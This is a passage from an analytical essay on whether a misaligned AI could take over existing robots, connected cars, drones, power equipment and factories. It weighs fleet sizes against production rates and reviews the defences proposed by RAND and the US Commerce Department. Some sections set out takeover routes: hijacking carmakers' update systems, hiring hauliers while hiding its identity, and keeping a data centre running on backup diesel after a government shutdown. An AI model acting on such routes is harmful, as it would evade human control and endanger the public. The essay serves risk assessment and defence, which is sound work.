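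Once the new factories were running, the existing stock would matter very little. At 1.5 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need only 11 days to make as many as exist today, so an AI would gain far more by waiting than by seizing today's unreliable ones.

### Security

The number of those future robots an AI could control depends on how manufacturers build them. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND worry about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat because it is already inside the home or workplace it would harm.

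The paper argues about possible risks but doesn't test how easily anyone could take over such robots. Its chart of robot numbers, meant to show the scale of the problem, adds up mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, few of which have hands. So far, only a small number of humanoids have the most worrying combination of abilities, and most of these can't do much without a person in control.

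Vermeer and colleagues think specialised robots are much safer than general-purpose ones, because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. They suggest giving each robot only the sensors, strength and computing power its job requires. In the earlier formula, this keeps f low for anyone who steals the robot. Other suggestions would lower c, such as letting robots accept wireless commands only from authorised controllers and software updates only while plugged into an approved charging station. They would also require a way to shut robots down safely by radio.

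Each of these rules has a drawback. A weaker robot that can do only one job is worth less to its owner, and Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that few, if any, broad restrictions would avoid harming the economy. They also expect bans to be hard to enforce when millions of robots are in use. American rules would have limited effect on humanoids, since Chinese companies make at least 86% of them according to every count above that includes their share.

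A rule that robots can update their software only at charging stations would stop a stranger from changing a robot's software while it works. It would do little if the AI controlled the manufacturer's update system, because humanoids need charging every few hours and each would receive the new software at its next charge. A safer version of the rule would have people check every update before it reached the stations and keep a copy of the old software that cannot be changed over any network.

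Vermeer and colleagues also suggest banning very general AI from robot controllers and using narrower software that can only navigate and do the job at hand. Humanoid companies are trying to do the opposite, because a humanoid that can't adapt to new tasks has little advantage over a cheaper machine. If they succeed, robot owners will install general AI themselves. A misaligned model could then run thousands of robots with permission, much as it would already run on its developer's chips, and rules against hijacking wouldn't apply.

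## Cars, trucks and drones

People own more than 300 times as many motor vehicles as industrial robots. Around 1.55 billion vehicles were in use by 2023, according to a figure from OICA, the international association of carmakers, given in the encyclopedia article *Motor vehicle*. The marketing firm Hedges & Company projects 1.738 billion for 2027 in *How Many Cars Are There In The World?* (2026). Manufacturers produced 96.4 million vehicles in 2025, according to OICA's *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*. If about 1.6 billion vehicles were in use that year, they equalled nearly 17 years of production at the 2025 rate, twice the figure for industrial robots and eleven times the figure for AI chips.

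Other estimates of the stock would change this by a few years. *Vehicle Use Indicators, World, 1950-2025*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, lists one registered car for every 6.9 people in 2025. That is about 1.2 billion cars, probably excluding trucks and buses, and equals twelve years of production. Either way, someone who seized every vehicle on earth at the start of 2026 would still have more than everyone else in the late 2030s, provided the seized vehicles kept running.

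### From 1.6 billion to a few thousand

An AI can control a vehicle remotely only if the vehicle has a data connection. The research firm Berg Insight estimates that 338 million cars, about one vehicle in five, had an active built-in connection at the end of 2025, according to I-Connect007. Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* gives a higher figure of 362 million for 2024, perhaps because it includes cars whose owners have let the connection lapse. Carmakers built a connection into 83% of new cars in 2025, or 72.6 million. The connected stock equals only 4.7 years of connected-car production at that rate, because connected cars are much newer than other cars.

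Fewer cars accept software updates over that connection. ABI Research, in *A Smooth Journey to Next-Generation Vehicles Depends on Automotive Over-the-Air (OTA) Updates*, counted 67.76 million vehicles with a subscription to such updates in 2023 and forecast 418.6 million by 2030. Growth at a constant yearly rate between those figures would give about 110 million in 2025. No single company updates all of them. BMW can update more than nine million cars, according to BMW Group's *10 million and counting*, but the customer has to start each installation. The supplier WirelessCar connects over 17 million cars for several carmakers, according to its *A glance in the rearview mirror* (2025), but it may not be able to change their software.

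Some remote updates to cars bring only new maps or music apps. In newer designs, carmakers can also change driver assistance and battery management remotely, the International Energy Agency reports in *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles*. Tesla has used remote updates to address recalls of 1.68 million cars, according to ABI Research's *Tesla Uses OTA Updates for Feature Upgrades*.

To drive a car, software also needs motors that turn the wheels and work the brakes, and cameras or other sensors to see the road. General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, had more than 500,000 subscribers in autumn 2025, according to S&P Global (2025), and about 625,000 by the end of the year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Connected Car Revenue Gap*. Tesla has built more than eight million cars, most of which can steer themselves within a lane. So between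 9 million and all 110 million of the cars that accept updates can steer by software. The number is probably in the tens of millions, since lane-keeping has become common in new cars.

Nearly all of these cars need a driver who watches the road. Waymo in the United States and companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai in China run driverless taxis, but each had roughly one to three thousand at the end of 2025. The world total was probably below 10,000, though these fleets are growing.

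| Vehicles | Number in 2025 | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| All motor vehicles in use | about 1.6 billion | 1 |
| Cars with an active data connection | 338 million | 5 |
| Cars that accept remote software updates | about 110 million | 15 |
| Those that software can steer and brake while a driver watches | 9 to 110 million | 15 to 180 |
| Vehicles that drive on public roads without a driver | under 10,000 | 160,000 |

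The drop to the last row is by far the largest, and it depends more on software than on hardware. A very capable AI might drive many of the cars in the row above without any hardware changes. Cotra argues that better software could make existing humanoid robots useful, and the same argument would apply to tens of millions of cars, compared with tens of thousands of humanoids.

How well the AI would have to drive depends on how long it needed the cars. Unlike a robotaxi company, a hostile AI wouldn't have to convince regulators that its cars were very safe, but it would lose the cars it crashed. If it drove each car 200 kilometres a day and wrecked one every 1,000 kilometres on average, the average car would last five days, and fewer than 1% would still be running after a month. That might not matter for a single trip, but a supply network that has to run for years would need driving close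 to the human standard.

The driving software would also have to fit on the car's own computer. Steering from a data centre would require live video, which uses about 1.8 gigabytes an hour at a modest four megabits per second. Berg Insight estimates that the average connected car used 6.2 gigabytes in 2025, so each remotely driven car would use a normal year's data in about three and a half hours. Mobile phone companies would notice a million cars doing this and could disconnect them.

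### What a vehicle can do without people

A driverless taxi works as a business partly because passengers load themselves. A large truck carries perhaps fifty times as much as a car, which makes it much more useful for building anything, but someone with a forklift has to load it and someone else has to unload it. Without these workers, an AI that took control of a truck could deliver only what was already on board.

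Fuel runs out quickly too. A car with a range of 500 kilometres that averages 50 kilometres an hour stops after ten hours unless someone refuels or recharges it. Staff at robotaxi depots do this, as well as cleaning sensors, changing tyres and collecting stuck cars. With a few hundred robots that could handle a charging cable, an AI might keep several thousand cars moving for a while. Replacing a worn wheel bearing is much harder and requires a supply of spare parts.

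Vehicles on private land need less human help. Mines already run driverless dump trucks on roads that nobody else uses, and excavators load them. But people repair the trucks and excavators, and a dump truck that weighs hundreds of tonnes can't leave the mine by road.

An AI with money could hire a haulage company instead of controlling trucks itself. The company's drivers take instructions by phone and know how to deal with a flat tyre or a locked gate. The AI could then use the ordinary vehicles in the first row of the table, including those with no data connection. The drivers might stop if they learned who they were working for, so the AI would have to hide its identity or have their consent.

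Disabling vehicles is much easier than using them. A disabled car needs no loading, fuel or repair, and a single software fault could stop many cars at once. This would serve the least demanding of the three goals, which is harm or leverage. But it would also hurt an AI that needed the vehicles to deliver its spare parts.

### What the American government concluded

In February 2024, the White House stated in *Biden-Harris Administration Takes Action to Address Risks of Autos from China* that people could remotely pilot or disable connected vehicles, and asked for action against cars with Chinese technology. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described a worst case in which an adversary shut down or took control of all its vehicles in the United States at once.

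The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule that followed. In its proposal, the Bureau (2024) concluded that the systems that connect a car to the outside world or drive it automatically have extensive control over steering, braking, speed and ignition. If many cars failed together, they could block major roads, and collisions could damage bridges, tunnels and nearby power or telephone equipment. The Bureau thought the effects could be worst if the failures hit fleets that serve water, energy or other essential services.

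Nobody is known to have disabled a national fleet of cars, so this scenario is a projection. Cars are parked about 95% of the time, so if nine million cars across many countries failed at a random moment, roughly 450,000 would be moving, and far more during rush hour. The rest would not start the next morning. Tow trucks, most of which would still work, could clear the roads in hours or days, but getting all nine million cars running again might take much longer.

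The final rule bans imports and sales of passenger cars with connection or driving software from companies with close links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A ban on the connection hardware starts with model year 2030, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025). The rule as issued covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The Bureau left trucks and buses, the vehicles that could carry the most, for a separate rule because their supply chains are more complicated.

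The rule also doesn't apply to cars already on the road. If 18% of the world's vehicles are in the United States, as Hedges & Company estimate, that is about 313 million. Buyers there bought 16.7 million new ones in 2025, according to OICA. At that rate, a safety rule for new cars would take about 19 years to reach the whole fleet. The Bureau found that American vehicles contained relatively little Chinese or Russian technology in 2024, so it acted before many cars with that technology were in use. The same ban would do much less in a country whose drivers had already bought millions of them.

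In its final rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security worries mainly that Chinese and Russian law can force companies to cooperate with the security services. Its proposed rule gives a more general reason not to rely on security standards. Standards mostly protect a car against outsiders, and engineers can't harden it against the manufacturers and suppliers who need privileged access to maintain it. Carmakers also told the Bureau that they don't always know which suppliers can change the software in their cars, or when.

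The Bureau's reasoning also applies to a misaligned AI, though the Bureau doesn't mention one. If an American carmaker used AI to write and release its updates, the AI would already have the access the Bureau wants to deny Chinese suppliers. A rule based on a company's nationality wouldn't prevent this. Human checks on each update would help, as they would for robots, especially if carmakers sent the update to a few thousand cars before the rest. BMW lets customers start the installation, which also helps unless they always agree.

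In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, about one in a thousand of the world's vehicles, after two security researchers working from miles away made a journalist's Jeep lose power on a motorway. The company posted USB sticks with corrected software to owners, and its mobile network partner blocked the remote route into the cars. The case shows that people can block remote access to more than a million cars within days, and a smooth loss rate leaves out sudden losses like this. It doesn't show that anyone could have controlled cars from every maker at once, because the researchers had to find a flaw in one company's system.

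Makers and dealers can also use the connection to disable stolen vehicles, as a dealer did with tractors that Russian troops stole in Ukraine in 2022. An AI that took over a fleet would have to stop everyone else with access from disabling the vehicles.

### Drones in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine use up drones almost as fast as factories deliver them. Most of the small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera. An FPV usually carries explosives and destroys itself when it hits its target.

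Nearly all the production figures come from governments at war, which have reasons to exaggerate their own output and sometimes the enemy's. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine expects to make six to seven million FPVs in 2026. President Zelensky claims that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and wants to make 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). The Ukrainian defence ministry says Russia plans to make more than seven million FPVs in 2026, three million more than in 2025, according to *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (Portal Obronny, 2026, in Polish).

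Both countries also make larger drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. Ukraine made about 300 of these a day in August 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put Russia's output of Shahed-type drones at 404 a day in an interview summarised in *Russia intends to launch up to 1,000 drones over Ukraine every day*.

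| Drones | Yearly output | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, FPVs, expected for 2026 | 6 to 7 million | 16,000 to 19,000 |
| Ukraine, all drones, Zelensky's figure | 10 million | 27,000 |
| Russia, FPVs, planned for 2026 | over 7 million | over 19,000 |
| Ukraine, long-range | 110,000 | 300 |
| Russia, Shahed-type | 147,000 | 404 |

Some of these figures may describe what factories could make if someone paid them. Andriy Tkachuk, a Ukrainian major and political analyst, told 24 Канал (*Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году*, 2026) that Ukrainian companies could build almost 20,000 drones a day but that funding for the orders was uncertain. He also expected some of the drones to go to buyers in Europe.

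Neither army publishes its drone reserves, but delivery figures limit how large they can be. Ukraine's defence ministry received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). (This is a 270% rise in deliveries, not a 370% rise in production as the headline says.) If deliveries had grown this fast every year and soldiers had never flown a drone, the stock from all earlier years would equal 1/(3.7 − 1), or 0.37, of the latest year's deliveries, which is about four and a half months' supply. Slower growth in earlier years would raise this limit, but soldiers have flown a great many of those drones, so the real reserve is more likely to last weeks.

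The same reasoning gives a looser limit for Russia. If Russia had used none of its roughly four million FPVs from 2025, they would last seven months at the 2026 rate. Russia could take thousands of tanks out of Soviet storage, but it had no similar stockpile of old drones. Stored drones also quickly become less useful, because each side keeps changing its radio signals and jammers.

Loss figures are scarcer than production figures. In 2023, researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. At the planned rate for 2026, Ukrainian factories would make that many in about half a day. Foreign donations don't last long. Portal Obronny reports that Britain is sending 120,000 drones, which equals about six days of Ukraine's planned output.

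Long-range drones are used up just as quickly. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia ordered more than 100,000 drones for 2026 and replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them (Katola 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). Syrskyi expects Russia to aim for up to 1,000 launches a day. At that pace, 100,000 drones would last 100 days.

An AI that seized every drone in both armies' depots could therefore fight at the current pace for weeks or, at most, a few months. After that it would need the factories, along with their workers and suppliers. But drone production can grow much faster than production of chips or cars. Many people doubted Zelensky when he pledged a million drones a year at the end of 2023, but by July 2026 he was claiming ten times as many. A small drone consists mostly of motors, a battery, a camera and a frame, and workers can assemble it on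 a bench. Production delays would therefore give people little protection against drones, and they would have to rely more on controlling the parts and explosives.

Drones also need many people. Syrskyi says Russia plans to expand its drone forces from 101,000 soldiers to 165,500 by the end of 2026, and Russia has cut operator training from three months to two. Seven million FPVs a year would be about 42 for each of the 165,500 soldiers, or less than one a week. An AI could replace the pilots, who do the most skilled work, but other soldiers charge the batteries, attach the explosives and carry the drones to the front, which software can't do.

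Ground robots have taken over some of this transport work. Zelensky said in April that they had carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, about 240 a day. He also said that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. If that is accurate, machines can already take ground from soldiers, at least when the soldiers surrender. People still steered and supplied these machines, and Ukraine plans to make only tens of thousands of ground robots a year.

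Civilian drones are a larger stock. If each drone lasted three years, the worldwide output that Denain and Rivière estimate would add up to about 38 million drones, or about 19 million if half went to the war and never returned. A tenth of that stock would cover three to six months of Ukraine's planned use. However, most civilian drones are small camera drones that are usually switched off in a bag or cupboard. Even if an AI controlled the maker's software, it would have to wait for an owner to take the drone outside, unfold it and put in a charged battery. The drone could then fly for about half an hour from wherever the owner was.

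## Generators, transformers and spare grid equipment

Chips, robots and drones all need electricity, and power stations take years to build. But a data centre that is already running has power lines, transformers and a contract with the electricity company, so whoever controls it has to wait for new supply only if they want more electricity than the site can draw.

Going by Epoch AI's power figures for the two chips, replacing every H100 with GB200s would give a site about 1.7 times the computing power on the same electricity. But the new chips would have to come from current production, and they need liquid cooling, which many older buildings lack.

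### American power plants

The United States had roughly 1,250 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity at the end of 2025, counting batteries connected to the grid. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers added 53 GW during the year, the most since 2002, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. The stock equals about 24 years of additions at that rate, a higher ratio than for motor vehicles. If developers add the 86 GW they plan for 2026, the ratio falls to about 15 years.

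The figure varies widely between types of plant. EIA expects almost 70 GW of new solar capacity in 2026 and 2027 to increase the total by 49%, so the stock at the end of 2025 was about 140 GW. The trade magazine North American Clean Energy reports that additions of 15.8 GW increased battery capacity by 58% in 2025, which brought the stock to about 43 GW.

| Type | Stock at the end of 2025 | Added in a year | Years of production |
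|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,250 GW | 53 GW (2025) | 24 |
| Natural gas | about 500 GW | 6.3 GW (planned for 2026) | 80 |
| Solar | about 140 GW | 27.2 GW (2025) | 5 |
| Batteries | about 43 GW | 15.8 GW (2025) | 2.7 |

The 80-year figure for gas depends as much on what developers have chosen to build as on what factories can make. Most of the capacity they added in 2002 ran on gas, so American companies have built gas plants much faster in the past.

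Solar panels are quicker to replace, but on average they produce less than their capacity, which is the most a plant can produce at one moment. EIA puts solar generation at 290 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of 33 GW, or about a quarter of capacity. At that ratio, the 43.4 GW of solar that developers plan to add in 2026 would average about 11 GW. That could run about ten million H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's rate of 900 per megawatt, if there were enough batteries to supply power at night.

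Existing power plants produce far more electricity than AI chips use. EIA's forecasts imply that American plants generated about 4,260 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of 490 GW. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of that year, they would have drawn about 18 GW, less than 4% of American output. An AI that controlled the grid could in principle run many more chips by cutting off other customers, though some of those customers make the parts and fuel the AI would need.

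A site's grid connection can carry only so much power, and a bigger one requires new lines, switches and transformers. Manufacturers of large gas turbines are quoting delivery dates around 2030, and American buyers of large transformers commonly wait two to four years. For Colossus 1 in Memphis, xAI avoided some of the wait by bringing in gas turbines on trailers. This works only while there are turbines to rent and the site has a gas supply.

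### Backup generators

Most large data centres can keep running for a while without the grid. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes, and then diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for a day or two.

A diesel generator makes a little under four kilowatt-hours per litre. A 100-megawatt data centre would burn about 640,000 litres a day, or 19 tanker trucks' worth. If all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 ran on diesel, they would need about 350 trucks a day.

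If a government disconnected a data centre from the grid to stop a misaligned AI, backup generators could keep it running for a day or two. Staff could switch the generators off sooner if they were willing and could get in. To keep the generators running longer, whoever held the site would need regular fuel deliveries by tanker truck, which the authorities could stop on the road.

The US Department of Energy estimated in January 2026 that more than 35 GW of backup generation was unused across the country. That is about twice what the world's AI chips were drawing, but the generators are scattered among hospitals, water companies, shops, offices and data centres. Running them all at full power would take roughly 220 million litres of fuel a day, more than a third of the diesel and heating oil that Americans use. Manufacturers rate most standby generators for only a couple of hundred hours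 a year, so many would break down within weeks.

Small generators are among the easiest machines to move. In Reuters' *Eastern Europe holds the key to keeping Ukraine's power on* (2022), the Ukrainian prime minister says businesses had imported 500,000 of them after Russia began attacking the country's power stations that October. If they averaged five kilowatts, which is a guess, they added up to 2.5 GW, or about a sixth of Ukraine's peak demand of 16 GW. The country also needed 17,000 large units for uses such as hospitals and water pumps, but these were much harder to find. A Polish manufacturer was turning down orders because it couldn't get enough engines.

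### Why large transformers are hard to replace

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Long power lines run at hundreds of thousands of volts because high voltage wastes less energy, but servers need a few hundred. Electricity therefore passes through several transformers between a power station and a chip.

A government laboratory estimates that the United States has 60 to 80 million small transformers, including the ones on poles in residential streets. According to the Department of Energy, it has only tens of thousands of large ones, which can handle about 100 megawatts or more. A 100-megawatt data centre would need 2,000 small transformers of a common 50-kilowatt size. It would still need a large transformer to bring the voltage down from the main line, because the small ones accept only a few thousand volts.

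Manufacturers build large transformers to order. Each has to suit the voltages on both sides, the amount of power it handles and often the layout of the substation, so a transformer from one site may not work at another. Large transformers weigh between 100 and 400 tons, and North American railways have only about 30 of the special cars that carry the heaviest. Moving one by road means checking every bridge on the route.

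Large transformers last around 40 years. A company with 1,000 of them therefore replaces about 25 a year, and if a new one takes two and a half years to arrive, about 60 are on order at any time. Most of these are planned replacements. The company also needs spares for sudden failures, and each one costs millions and may fit only a few of its sites.

American electricity companies reduce this cost by sharing spares. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the industry set up the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, whose members agree to sell spares to a member that loses transformers in a terrorist attack. Grid Assurance, which several utilities own, keeps spares in warehouses for its subscribers. The Department of Energy considered a national reserve but recommended in 2017 that the country rely on industry programmes like these. These programmes are meant to replace lost transformers,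 so they hold far too few to supply many new data centres.

### Ukraine's second-hand equipment

Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have repeatedly hit Ukraine's power stations and substations. Ukraine couldn't wait for factories to replace everything, so it asked other countries for equipment they no longer used. It gave European governments a list of about 10,000 items, and the head of Lithuania's power grid told Reuters that the Ukrainians would even take broken equipment and repair it.

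One of the first large items was an autotransformer, whose two voltages share a winding, making it lighter than an ordinary transformer of the same power. A factory in Soviet Ukraine had built it in 1980, and Lithuania had since stopped using it. Workers needed two weeks to remove the detachable parts and drain the oil, after which it still weighed nearly 200 tonnes. By 21 December 2022 it was ready to travel by sea to Romania and then overland to Ukraine. According to Espreso's *Ukraine gets powerful autotransformer from Lithuania for damaged substation* (2023), Ukraine announced its arrival on 1 March 2023 but still had to install it.

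About three months passed between the start of the work in Lithuania and the announcement in Ukraine. Making a new autotransformer of the same type would take about two years and cost over €2.5 million, according to Lithuania.lt's *Second Aid Package Reaches Ukraine to Rebuild Energy Infrastructure*, which describes a second autotransformer that followed later in 2023. Litgrid (2025), the Lithuanian grid operator, estimates that the price of a new one had risen to more than €4.5 million by May 2025.

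Litgrid sent four autotransformers in just over two and a half years, the last in October 2025. It could spare them because it was modernising its own grid. The supply of second-hand transformers therefore depended partly on how fast other countries replaced theirs, which depends on new production.

Power stations are far larger than transformers. In April 2024, Ukraine's energy minister said it would be impossible to make the necessary power station equipment from scratch before winter, the Kyiv Independent reported. Ukrainian specialists were already looking for parts in Lithuania. Ukrainian energy expert Gennadiy Ryabtsev told the news site Apostrophe (2024) that moving stations of up to 50 megawatts made sense, but he didn't see how anyone would transport larger ones.

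Three months later, Lithuania agreed to give away a much larger one, the Vilnius station, which could produce 360 megawatts of electricity and 600 megawatts of heat. Its owner, Ignitis Gamyba, had closed it in 2015 because it was expensive to run, but had kept the equipment in working order. The Lithuanian energy minister expected it to be running in Ukraine that winter, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Lithuania transfers CHP plant*.

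Moving the power station took much longer. The owner and a Ukrainian electricity company signed the agreement in July 2024, and lorries carried equipment away from September 2024 until October 2025, according to the Ministry of Energy of Lithuania's *Ignitis Gamyba Allocates €1.1 Million in Humanitarian Aid for Ukraine’s Critical Infrastructure* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission delivers thermal power plant to supply power for 1 million Ukrainians* reports 149 shipments and 2,399 tonnes over 11 months. Forty of the loads were oversized, and the heaviest pieces weighed about 172 tonnes each. Ignitis Gamyba gives different totals of 145 lorries and 2,681 tonnes.

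Ryabtsev was partly right. The station did reach Ukraine, but it seems to have been used, at least in part, for spare parts rather than rebuilt. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had said that workers would rebuild it there, but the Commission later reported that the equipment had been crucial to emergency repairs in several parts of the country. The million people in the Commission's headline are the number the equipment could supply, not necessarily the number it does.

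Neither country publishes how long installation took, and the Lithuanian ministry does not name the power stations that received the equipment, for security reasons. The times below therefore end when the equipment arrived, except where the table gives an estimate for a new order.

| Equipment | Used or new | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First Lithuanian autotransformer | Used | About 3 months from preparation to arrival |
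| Vilnius power station | Used | 2 months from agreement to first shipments, 15 to the last |
| Autotransformers from American aid | New | About a year to make and deliver |
| Large transformers, estimate by the Ukrainian power company DTEK | New | 9 months to 2 years |
| Autotransformer, Lithuanian estimate | New | About 2 years |

RBC-Ukraine reports that the American autotransformers in the third row were already operating by January 2024, in regions that Russia had hit hardest the winter before. New equipment could therefore arrive soon enough to help when a government paid for it and ordered it early. Japan also delivered three autotransformers worth more than $20 million in late 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Japan hands over 3 autotransformers worth more than $20 million to Ukrenergo* (2026). Second-hand equipment mattered most in the first months after an attack, before new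 orders could arrive.

The formula for comparing old and new machines assumes that the usable stock is ready on the first day. But equipment that has to be taken apart, transported and reassembled also has a lead time, and for the last parts of the Vilnius station it was at least as long as for some new transformers. Ukraine had willing donors, EU funding, Poland's help with transport and its own crews to install the equipment. An AI trying to move a stolen power station would have trouble getting any of this support, so it would do better to use power stations where they stand.

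### What did not fit

Lithuania's transformers were so useful because both countries inherited Soviet grids that use the same voltages, including 330 kilovolts. Poland borders Ukraine, but its main lines run at 400 and 220 kilovolts, so most of its large transformers would not fit. Ukraine's highest voltage, 750 kilovolts, is rare in the rest of Europe.

Power station equipment is similarly hard to match. By May 2024, Russian attacks had reduced the available capacity of DTEK, Ukraine's largest private power company, by 80%. To restore its stations before the next winter, the company needed equipment including six generators, three turbines and 21 transformers. DTEK told S&P Global (2024) that it had turned down several offers because the equipment was incompatible. The control room systems had to be new, and the restored units couldn't run without them. A lot of second-hand equipment can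 therefore sit idle for lack of one part that only a factory can supply.

DTEK's main obstacle was the queue for equipment, not money. Manufacturers had full order books and wouldn't move DTEK ahead of customers who had already signed contracts. The equipment on a DTEK list for two large coal stations, which S&P Global published in 2024, adds up to about $155 million, less than a year's rent for the 10,000 hidden H100s in Clymer's scenario. An AI with plenty of stolen money would join the same queue, unless it could persuade someone near the front to sell their place.

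In spring 2024, DTEK dismantled its own Kurakhove power station and used the parts to repair others, because foreign deliveries would have taken months (Kryzhnyi, 2024, *Kurakhove Thermal Power Plant was dismantled into parts for repair*). This practice, called cannibalisation, works well because machines in the same fleet tend to use the same parts, but DTEK had to give up a whole power station to do it. Later that year, its engineers also found Slovak and Czech stations with generators and turbines "pretty much like ours" (DTEK, 2024, *How will Ukraine keep the lights on this winter?*).

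Even closed stations that look promising may have little useful equipment. By March 2026, Ukrainian engineers had inspected eight closed stations in five EU countries, but the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) named only one, in Riga, as having equipment that Ukrainian companies wanted. If that was the only one, f was about one in eight, even among stations that someone had already thought worth visiting.

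Getting the Latvian equipment out then took most of the year. By late June, Ukraine and its German partners had found the money to dismantle the Riga station, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Equipment from Riga CHPP-2 to be used to support Kyiv, Kharkiv* (2026). In November, about eight months after Ukraine announced its interest, 64.5 tonnes of equipment from closed Latvian stations reached the Kharkiv region, according to Objectiv's *Латвийская компания передала почти 65 т оборудования харьковским энергетикам* (2026, in Russian). The Vilnius station had yielded about 37 times that weight in equipment.

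By July 2026, Ukraine had received 3,300 tonnes of equipment from closed European power stations in 199 deliveries, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). Nearly all of it came from Lithuania, including 780 tonnes from the Ignalina nuclear power station, closed since 2009. Germany, with about thirty times Lithuania's population, had sent 88 tonnes in the first phase of its programme. Compatibility and a donor's willingness to do the work mattered much more than the size of the donor's power industry.

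These amounts are small compared with what Ukraine needed. Von der Leyen put the need for the winter of 2024 at 17 GW. The Vilnius station would have covered about 2% of that, even if workers had rebuilt all of it. Germany now plans to transfer an 84-megawatt power station, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Germany to send Ukraine 84-megawatt power plant* (2026). That would cover another half a percent.

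Spare equipment also runs out. European grid companies' stockpiles were already shrinking in 2022. By early 2025, S&P Global reported that warehouse stocks were depleted and that some items on DTEK's list had order backlogs of six months to a year. Other equipment becomes available only when owners replace working machines. Dutch owners expect to take down at least 486 wind turbines in the decade to 2035, about 49 a year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia wrecked Ukraine's grid*, and only some will go abroad.

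## Converting car factories to other products

When existing machines don't suit a job, an AI might use existing factories to make ones that do. It would rely on existing buildings, machine tools, suppliers and trained workers, but the machines they produced would be new. Car factories are the usual candidates because there are so many of them and car companies have switched to other products before.

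### The Second World War

American companies made about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, the government stopped most sales of new cars to civilians and ordered the industry to end production. The last civilian cars left the factories in February 1942, and companies made almost none for the next three years.

The country could manage this because it already had many cars. Nearly 30 million were on the road in 1941, equal to almost eight years of production, and the government rationed about half a million unsold ones to doctors and other essential users. The world's vehicles now equal nearly 17 years of production, so governments could convert most car factories for several years before running short of vehicles, as long as someone kept making spare parts.

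Ford built Willow Run, the most famous wartime plant run by a car company, on farmland near Detroit rather than converting a car factory. Ford broke ground in April 1941 and completed the plant's first B-24 bomber 17 months later, in September 1942. The plant had finished only 56 bombers by the end of that year. Output peaked in 1944, about three years after the groundbreaking, at 428 bombers in a month.

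To build the B-24 bomber, Ford used methods from the car industry more than machines. The company that designed the plane relied on skilled workers to adjust parts by hand, so Ford's engineers had to redraw the plans for parts that would fit without adjustment. Ford also pressed parts with hard steel dies, as it did for cars. Such dies are worth the cost over a long production run, but they take a long time to make or alter, and the Army Air Forces kept asking for design changes. Many workers also quit because there was too little housing near the plant.

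General Motors did convert existing factories, setting up a division in January 1942 to make navy planes at five of its East Coast plants. Grumman, which had designed the planes, sent some held together with temporary screws so that GM's workers could take them apart and see how they were made. The first Wildcat fighter from these plants flew about seven months after the division was founded. GM finished only a few dozen planes by the end of the year, but more than 13,000 by the end of the war. A Wildcat is much simpler than a four-engined bomber, so using existing buildings explains only part of the ten months GM saved compared with Willow Run.

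In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using the car industry's idle capacity to make 500 planes a day. Executives replied that only about 10 to 15% of their machine tools would suit aircraft work. They had little reason to look for a higher number because they were selling a lot of cars at the time. Once car production had stopped, they seem to have found uses for a larger share of the tools.

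Ordinary lathes, milling machines and grinders could make parts for guns and aircraft engines, but a die that pressed one model's bonnet or a machine that drilled holes in one design of engine block was useless for anything else. Converting old factories therefore also required new equipment. American companies bought new machine tools in huge numbers, and production of these tools rose about sixfold between 1939 and 1942.

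### Ventilators in 2020

Car companies converted factories again, on a much smaller scale, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the American government feared that hospitals would run out of ventilators. General Motors partnered with Ventec, a small ventilator company, in March 2020 and shipped the first machines about a month later. Ford worked with GE Healthcare on a simple ventilator designed by Airon, a Florida company that had been making about three a day. By around the end of August, GM had made 30,000 ventilators and Ford 50,000.

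The companies used very little of their car machinery. Ventilators are small enough to carry, and workers assembled them on benches in cleared-out parts plants. GM contributed floor space, staff and buyers who knew thousands of suppliers. Within days the buyers had found sources for about 95% of the parts, but they still needed 37 more, and a ventilator doesn't work if any essential part is missing.

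Both ventilators had a finished design, so this is about as fast as conversion gets. Even so, most arrived after the first wave of infections, and many went into a national reserve.

### Tesla's robot line

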